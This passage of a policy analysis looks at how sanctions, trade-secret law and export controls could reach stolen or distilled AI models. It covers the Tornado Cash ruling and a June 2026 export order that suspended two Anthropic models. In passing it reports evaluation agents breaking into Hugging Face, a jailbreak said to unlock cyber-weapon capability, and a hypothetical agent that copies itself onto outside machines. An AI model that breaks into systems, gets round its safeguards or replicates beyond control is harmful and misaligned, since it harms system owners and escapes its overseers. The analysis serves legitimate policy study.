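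The charge of hypocrisy is stronger as a rhetorical objection than as a legal one. American developers trained their models on material scraped from the internet, sometimes against the wishes of the people who made it, and Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government's concern is with military use. It cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Military use is a sound reason for the US government to act in its own interest, but it is less likely to persuade other countries that the United States is upholding a general rule, and the US government would need their help to reach foreign cloud companies.

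The proposal would ease pressure on companies that make verifiable commitments to stop distilling and dismantle their fraudulent accounts. But developers might be unable to tell whether a company had kept its word, because the proxy services that hid the copying would also hide a resumption. The approach still has a better chance against distillation than against theft, because a copier has to return to each new model and can be offered something in exchange for stopping.

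### Applying these measures to stolen weights

Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a closed model, takes them abroad and sells them through a broker. The buyer rents a data centre in a third country and raises money from investors to sell access to the model. The 2022 Act already gives officials the powers they need against the broker and the buyer. Both benefit from the theft of a trade secret, and both should have known that something was wrong, since no developer of a closed frontier model sells its weights through a broker.

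Hosts are harder to reach under the Act, because a data centre that runs the model after the theft has arguably supported the use of the secret, not the theft itself. Executive Order 13694 works better against hosts because it covers material support for anyone already blocked, provided that officials can first show the cyber-enabled activity that the order requires. OFAC could block the buyer and tell the likely hosts, and any host that kept serving the buyer would then risk being listed itself. That risk would be enough to deter most commercial providers. Export controls could add pressure, though it is unsettled how far they cover remote use of chips.

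Investors should be sanctioned later and on a higher standard of proof, for the reasons shown by the MiraclePlus dispute. They also matter less than they did to Zhisuan, because a buyer who already has a finished model needs money more to grow than to get the model working. Ordinary users are hardly worth pursuing. If the thief publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them within days. American sanctions law also exempts informational materials, though how far that exemption covers software is contested.

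The three-phase order suits distillation, where the aim is to change future conduct, but it would be a mistake for stolen weights. Every week of warnings gives the holder time to make copies and find new buyers. The restrictions on hosting should come first, together with a freeze on the broker's and buyer's assets.

The 2026 cases are least encouraging on speed. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero almost four months after Williams pleaded guilty, and Zhisuan nearly three years after Ding's last download. After a delay as long as Zhisuan's, newer models would have overtaken a stolen one, so sanctions would punish the holder but would have done little to constrain him. Acting within days would mean relying on the developer's account of the theft before any court had examined it. Mistakes would be more common, so officials should start with restrictions they can lift quickly and give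 a prompt hearing to any host or company that says it has been wrongly named.

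## Sanctions on software without an owner: Tornado Cash

The sanctions over Operation Zero and Zhisuan all named people or companies. In August 2022, the US Treasury had gone further and listed the addresses of computer programs that nobody owned or could switch off. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had no power to do this. The ruling bears on what sanctions could do about AI models that have spread beyond anyone's control.

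### How the mixer worked and why the Treasury listed it

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of payments that many independent computers keep and anyone can read. A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same sum to a new address, using a mathematical proof that the code matches one of the deposits without revealing which one. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that a pool with one depositor gives no privacy, while in a pool with 1,000 depositors an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person.

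The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run when a user sends them money or instructions. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers could at first change the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove at least 20 of the contracts, including the pools. People still controlled other parts of the service, including a website and a register of relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee so that users don't have to pay from a traceable account. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on optional features but could not change the pools.

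The Treasury listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 under Executive Order 13694, the hacking order it later used against Operation Zero. It said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including the Lazarus Group, North Korean hackers whose thefts help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The $7 billion is probably closer to the total that passed through the service. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit. One user who later sued had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would target him.

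The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, including the 20 or more that nobody could change. In November 2022 the Treasury replaced it with a listing of 53 addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its token holders. Americans could still read and copy the code but could not use it to move money, and those with deposits in the pools had to apply for a licence to withdraw them.

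### The Fifth Circuit's argument

Six users sued. A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury in August 2023, and on 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision. Judge Don Willett's argument for the court has four steps:

1. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.
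2. Property, in its ordinary meaning, must be capable of being owned.
3. Nobody can own the unalterable pool contracts, because nobody can control them or keep anyone else from using them.
4. The contracts are therefore not property, and the Treasury cannot block them under the act.

The act doesn't define property, so Willett relied on dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed it, and on Supreme Court cases that treat the right to exclude others as central to ownership. The Supreme Court had ruled a few months earlier, in *Loper Bright*, that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. For the third step, he noted that the listing had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

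The Treasury argued in the alternative that the pools were contracts or services, since its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and that an unalterable program has no second party behind it to make or accept an offer. The district judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. In the court's view, a service involves human effort, and the pools were closer to a tool that people use to provide one. The Treasury also compared the pools to patents, which are intangible but still property. The court replied that patents have owners, and that nothing in the record showed that Tornado Cash itself earned fees from the pools.

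The second and third steps depend on treating ownership and control as nearly the same thing. Someone may own the copyright in a program's text without controlling the running copy, but this objection doesn't help the Treasury much, since freezing the copyright would not stop anyone from using the pools.

The ruling is also narrower than is often assumed. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that the Treasury could list, or whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools. It accepted that developers could disconnect the contracts they still controlled, and its reasoning does not protect those contracts. The Lazarus Group remained under sanctions throughout. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the act and said Congress would have to fix them.

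### The delisting and the developers

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the district court. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the department attributed this to a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes a filing in which the Treasury argued that a delisting would end the lawsuit, and stressed that the appeals court had ruled only on unalterable contracts. The users wanted a judgment that would stop the Treasury from reimposing the sanctions, and they got one in April, when a Texas judge permanently barred it from enforcing them, as Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* (2025) reports.

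One developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement from DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that had opposed the sanctions. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) observes that there are always people involved in a technology. Neither an asset freeze on Semenov nor a prosecution depends on whether software is property, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic have brought prosecutions.

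A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev in May 2024 of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals by its nature and design, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In August 2025, an American jury found Roman Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer found guilty on 1 count in partial verdict* (2025). Semenov, whom prosecutors charged alongside Storm, had not faced trial, and the FBI was looking for him.

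Storm asked for an acquittal, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard arguments on 9 April 2026. When she asked whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime, the prosecutor said no but suggested that maintaining it could be. The government argues that Storm deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. Prosecutors asked for a retrial on the other two charges in October 2026, although a senior Justice Department official had said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. The distinction between writing a tool and running a service for known criminals would matter just as much to someone who publishes AI software.

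### What happened to use

The listing reduced use of the mixer, although it did not change the code. The New York Fed study by Brownworth and colleagues, which covers Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023, found that average weekly transactions fell by about 72 percent after the listing on 8 August 2022. Weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. New depositing addresses fell by about three-quarters. The TORN token had risen until the day before the listing, then lost 60 percent of its market value within days, which suggests that the announcement surprised people. The study has no unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so part of the long-run decline may reflect the general slump in cryptocurrency, but it is hard to explain the sudden drop in the week of the listing that way.

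Later studies measured a steeper initial fall. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, also covered two other blockchains and found that weekly Tornado Cash transactions fell by more than 90 percent on all three within a month. Wu and Bear, at the University of Cambridge, found a 97 percent fall in daily transactions on the main Ethereum version.

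Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool offers more privacy. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four Ethereum pools, all but the one for deposits of 100 ether, held more on average after the listing than before. The mixer's first months, when the pools were nearly empty, lower the earlier average somewhat, but the study also found balances returning close to their old peaks. Wu and Bear likewise found that deposits kept exceeding withdrawals. Cristodaro and colleagues, by contrast, write that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. This is doubtful, because subtracting the withdrawals they count from the deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, compared with a stated earlier level of more than 200,000. The pools probably kept enough money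 to be useful, particularly to patient users.

The listing worked by changing the behavior of people around the code. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges (companies that trade cryptocurrency for customers) blocked transfers involving the listed addresses. On Ethereum, specialist firms called builders choose the transactions that go into each new block of the record. Twelve builders assembled 79 percent of the blocks in the New York Fed sample. Several large ones kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year, then stopped in late August 2023, just after the district court upheld the sanctions. Titan Builder then handled most of the remaining transactions. Blocks containing these transactions earned lower fees than others, so the builders who continued were probably acting on principle. Builders seem to have cared whether the sanctions were lawful, which gives a government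 reason to establish its legal authority before it lists anything unusual.

The users who left were mainly people the Treasury was not targeting. According to Wu and Bear, the share of depositors who had received their funds from centralised exchanges, which usually check customers' identities, fell from about 14 percent before the sanctions to under 3 percent afterwards. They also cite a 2025 study that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78 percent of Ethereum security incidents up to the middle of that year. Many lawful users moved to Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of suspect addresses and had about 70 percent of the market in 2025.

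The effect of the delisting is less clear. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound in use by June 2025, only three months later, while Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, reports that use recovered quickly. Some of the later activity was criminal. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that a single hacker made $44 million of the roughly $57 million in deposits on 23 July.

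These results probably overstate what a listing could do to leaked model weights. A mixer hides each user's funds among everyone else's, so it works less well for those who remain when lawful users leave. A model's performance doesn't depend on how many people use it.

### Informational materials and published software

Even if a file of weights is property, another limit in the same statute may protect it. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using the emergency powers act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs, artworks and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the measures would have restricted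 the videos people shared there.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify as informational materials. It can be argued that they do, because the wording is broad. The list of examples is open-ended and includes CD-ROMs, which often carried software. Weights are numbers in a file, and people publish them alongside research papers and study them to learn how models work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it arguable that even a hosted model and its answers are informational materials. One company has made this claim in its lawsuit over the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

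On the other side, almost everything on the statute's list is something a person reads, watches or hears, whereas people load weights into a machine to get work done, and hardly anyone reads them for what they express. Willett used the same method in *Van Loon* when he interpreted "services" and "contracts" by looking at the items around them. The amendment also excludes exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Under several sanctions programmes, OFAC's regulations deny the exemption to software subject to the Commerce Department's export rules, although courts now owe the agency's interpretation less deference.

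This last point makes the matching exemption in export law important. Under the Commerce Department's rules, software is no longer subject to export control once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review, both exemptions protect the same free-speech interest in access to information. Together they suggest a workable line between published and secret weights. If a developer publishes its weights, they fall outside the export rules, and the Treasury loses its best reason for denying them the sanctions exemption. Weights that a company keeps secret are still subject to the export rules, and the claim that they are protected information is much weaker.

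The export rule exempts software that the public can get, which would let a thief end the controls on a stolen model by posting it online. The government would argue that the exemption applies only if the publisher had the right to release the software, and a court might well agree. But winning would achieve little, because a licence requirement can't recall a file that anyone can already download. The controls on chips would be unaffected either way.

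The Berman Amendment limits what the president may do about informational material, but it gives people no general immunity. The Treasury could still freeze a thief's bank account or forbid Americans to rent servers to a listed buyer. OFAC has long held that the exemption covers only material that already exists. On that view, an engineer who adapts a stolen model for a listed buyer is selling a service and gets no protection.

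### Who is left to name

Although Tornado Cash was designed to have no owner, governments could still name or pressure many people and firms connected to it. Leaked model weights would have similar people and firms around them.

| Part of Tornado Cash | Who controlled it | Nearest equivalent for leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Nobody | The public copies taken together |
| Website | Its operators | Sites that distribute the file |
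| Relayers | People who registered and earned fees | Firms that sell access to the model |
| Settlement of transactions | A few large block builders | Cloud companies that rent out chips |
| Conversion into ordinary money | Exchanges | Payment companies |
| Design and upkeep | Named developers | The thief, and anyone who maintains a version |

If weights leak to the public, the *Van Loon* ruling is a smaller obstacle to sanctions than it first appears. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, each copy can be owned, because it sits on a machine whose owner can delete it or refuse to share it. But many of those owners would have done nothing to threaten the United States, so officials would do better to pursue the thief and the companies that sell access to the model. However, the 2022 trade-secrets act may be no easier to apply to those companies than to other hosts.

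Stolen weights held by one thief don't raise this difficulty, because the thief can keep others out, which the court thought ownership required. The Treasury can also put any buyer, whether a person or a firm, on its sanctions list. The Berman Amendment is also a poor defence for someone hiding a trade secret.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, look more like software without an owner, because an agent is not a legal person and has no assets to freeze. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI was running the agents, so there was a company to hold responsible, and California sued it on 16 November.

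An agent that had copied itself onto outside machines and was acting for no one would be a harder case, and none of the sanctions laws discussed here has a category for it. It would still need computers that belong to someone. If the agent were paying for cloud servers, the provider could close the account without proving who or what was using it. If it had broken into other people's machines, sanctions would be the wrong tool, because the owners would be victims who needed help removing it.

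## Cutting off access to a running model: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Closing an account is the quickest measure available against someone who uses an AI model on another company's servers, because the provider does not have to find the user's assets or, in most cases, wait for a court. In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to withdraw commercial AI models from foreign users. Nobody had seized the models, but the order showed that a government can cut off access to a running model very quickly. It also cut off users it was not aimed at, because Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off worldwide.

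### From the first letter to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

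At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or "foreign person". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered many people living in America, including some of Anthropic's staff.

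Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening it suspended both models for all customers, including the Americans the order did not cover, and announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", named in its Annex A, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, though accounts of when Fable 5 came back differ by a day.

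| | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 26 June | Letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed to supply Fable 5 | To any foreign person | To any foreign person | No |
| Licence needed to supply Mythos 5 | To any foreign person | To any foreign person, except Annex A organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | No |
| Customers with Fable 5 | None | None | Everyone, from 1 July |
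| Customers with Mythos 5 | None | Approved US organisations | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding other partners |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he saw that risk. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to repair the weakness or withdraw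 the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Concern about unauthorised Chinese access also played a part, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. They found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller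 AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases but also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the weakness minor, but it named the models it had compared, so others could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). The government does not appear to have published that evaluation. On the public evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 denied foreign intelligence services very little they could not get elsewhere. The government's wider worry was more reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects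 someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a model's full range of cyber abilities.

### Weights, outputs or use

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second, in the department's regulations, allows is-informed letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in particular countries. An export licence makes sense only if something is exported, and neither provision makes clear what, if anything, leaves the country when a customer in Toronto types a question to a model in Virginia. It could be the weights, the model's outputs or the use of the model.

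The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. Sending the file abroad would be an ordinary export. Sharing it within the United States could also count, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to the weights, that could count as an export to Canada. But customers never receive the weights, so the rule would cover some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its users. Rozenshtein points out that this reading could lock out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

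The government has also hesitated to control model weights at all. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, and did not enforce it.

A more inventive legal basis for the order is that the models' outputs are technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which might include a working plan for a cyber attack. The release would be clear, because the user reads the answer. Rozenshtein raised this possibility on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made the argument harder to defend, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help to develop or use.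 As the Harvard Law Review essay adds, most of the outputs did not yet exist, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

The government needed to restrict the last of the three, use, but restricting use has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. The House evidently saw a gap too, since it passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access.

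The government's best answer is that distillation lets a foreign laboratory obtain some of the technology through access alone. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code (the version programmers write and read) from its object code (the version a computer runs), yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that risk does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a model's answers one. The analogy is persuasive, although distillation may take much less work than reconstructing a large program.

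The order's breadth was another problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says BIS normally uses these letters to stop sales to particular buyers, mainly of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The military-intelligence rule also covers only a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to require a licence for Canadian, British or Japanese nationals, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

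Procedure was also in dispute. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licences. That may settle the question for the military-intelligence ground, but it doesn't obviously do so for the emerging-technology ground.

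On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over the order in the federal court in Washington. Legion was an American customer of Anthropic, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In case the government fell back on the emergency powers act, Legion also cited that act's exemption for informational materials. Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No court appears to have ruled since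 on whether any statute authorised the order.

The uncertainty would matter less in a real seizure than it did in June. If a thief tried to move stolen weights out of the United States, the government could treat that as an export without a new legal theory. If the seizer were a foreign party using a hosted model, the Treasury could block that party, but it has no equivalent of a private letter that binds one company the same day. The Commerce Department could act first, and the Treasury could follow once officials had identified the seizer.

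Neither letter applied to Americans. They lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and a citizen who had taken over an account at a federal agency would have needed no licence to keep using it. Deemed-export law is therefore poorly suited to stopping an official or executive who usurps power in the developer's home country. The provider would have to rely on its terms of service or a court order instead.

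### How finely a provider can aim

The first letter barred every foreigner unless the government licensed an exception. The second was narrower: it named the organisations the government trusted and left the restrictions in place for everyone else, whereas a targeted sanction usually names those it restricts. This worked for Mythos 5 because the model had only ever had a few customers, all organisations Anthropic already knew. Fable 5 was part of a service with hundreds of millions of users, too many to list in an annex.

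The second letter also fixed a self-defeating part of the first by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. Any order made during a seizure should include this kind of exemption from the start, since the engineers best able to remove an intruder may well be foreign.

To comply with the first letter without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed proof of each user's citizenship or permanent residence. A payment card shows where the bank is, and an internet address shows at best where the user is, so a French student in Boston could pass both tests. The company would have had to ask for a passport or residence card, match it to a live photograph, and repeat the check periodically because people share and sell accounts. An employer with a business account would have had to certify the status of each employee who used it. Customers such as Legion, which build their own products on Anthropic's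 models, would also have had to check their users and report the results to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A full system would take months to build, and many people would reasonably object to showing a passport to use a chatbot.

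To detect a seizure, the provider needs to know who controls an account today and whether that person has any right to it. Nationality is mostly irrelevant to this. Large customers could agree in advance on a list of authorised administrators, give each of them a physical security key, and name an outside contact who can report a takeover. The provider could then freeze an account when someone replaced all the administrators at once. These checks would help against a thief with a stolen password, but would do little against a general or chief executive already on the list.

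Closing accounts also works only briefly if anyone can open new ones. The proxy services in the distillation campaigns replaced banned accounts within hours. To keep a seizer out, a provider also has to check the identity of new customers, at least those who want its strongest models or very large volumes. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that this lets private companies control access to strategic technology, although their commercial incentives do not always match the public's interest.

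### Two customers cut off by Microsoft

Two earlier cut-offs by Microsoft were much more precise because each involved one customer whose accounts the company could identify. Neither customer had seized anything, and both lost ordinary software or cloud services rather than a frontier model.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns just under half of it. The EU put Nayara on its Russia sanctions list on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost access to their email, Teams accounts and some of the company's data. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and by 30 July Microsoft had restored the services.

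Nayara's ownership makes the case relevant to sanctions on captured companies. Rosneft's stake of just under 50 percent would have fallen short of the American ownership test, so Nayara was exposed because the EU named the company itself. The cut-off stopped office work but not the refinery. Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it had gone further than it needed to, though with large European subsidiaries it had good reason to be cautious while it worked out what EU law required.

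The second case began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate and, without any government order, disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It announced the decision on 25 September, saying that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

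Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military and does not appear to have reversed the cut-off. But the cut-off came seven weeks after the first report, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of that report, so the unit lost a supplier but probably very little information. Microsoft also said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files, so a provider may know exactly who a customer is but little about what the customer is doing.

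Having no time to prepare was hard on Nayara, which was running a lawful business. Unit 8200, however, had time to leave. A provider dealing with a suspected seizer would do better to suspend service first and review the decision within a day or two. It should preserve the customer's data during the suspension, because a captured company's lawful managers will need it back.

### Losing control of the servers or keys

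All these cut-offs worked because the provider still controlled the machines and the credentials. They would have had no effect on a stolen copy running elsewhere.

If an armed group occupied a data centre, the provider could cancel the accounts of everyone connected with the group and disconnect the site from its network. The weights on the site would be harder to protect. A provider can encrypt them and keep the keys elsewhere, so that a machine that loses power can't reload the model without permission. But a machine generally has to decrypt the weights to run them, and a skilled intruder who kept the machines on might be able to copy the weights from memory. To prevent this, the provider would have to erase the model remotely within minutes, before it could be sure what was happening. A false alarm would interrupt service for some hours, but the provider would have other copies of the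 model.

If the seizer takes over the provider itself, they gain the power to cut people off and can restore blocked accounts and close those of rivals. Refusal would then have to come from the cloud companies that own the servers or the firms that supply them.

Someone who loses access to a closed model can also switch to an open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a joint British and American test, published in July, of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in six or seven of ten. A cut-off would therefore have left a seizer who wanted to attack computer networks with a noticeably weaker but usable tool.

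### Costs to allies

The June order made no exception for allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries were cut off without warning or any contractual remedy. They also write that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

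They compare the order with America's control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an American ally, built its own system, Galileo, at great expense. They expect frontier AI to lead to similar duplication, but almost no country can train frontier models, so they recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, makes a similar prediction in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He writes that strict American controls sent buyers of goods such as night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption to other suppliers.

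Broad, unexplained shutdowns could make a cut-off less effective in a real seizure. Each one gives foreign customers a reason to move to systems that the US government cannot reach, and a seizer in one of those customers' countries would then be out of reach too. Refusing service only to one captured data centre or one stolen account would alarm those customers far less.

### The same power in the wrong hands

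An official who wanted to seize or punish an AI company could also use a private letter that takes effect at once. Lutnick imposed the order without published evidence or review by other departments. In the second letter he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

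There was reason to suspect retaliation, though nobody has shown that it explains the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

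In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for plans that rely on providers to refuse service to a seizer, because a provider could use the same ability to cut off a lawful government. A government worried about this may insist on a copy of the model that the company cannot alter or shut off.

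The companies accept some government power over their models. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models after outside assessment, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a statutory agency with several remedies short of a shutdown. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and monitoring. For more serious weaknesses, the agency could restrict who uses the model or require closer logging. In an acute emergency, it could complete a review within 72 hours and impose a temporary order. It would then have to give written findings within 30 days, subject to court review, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

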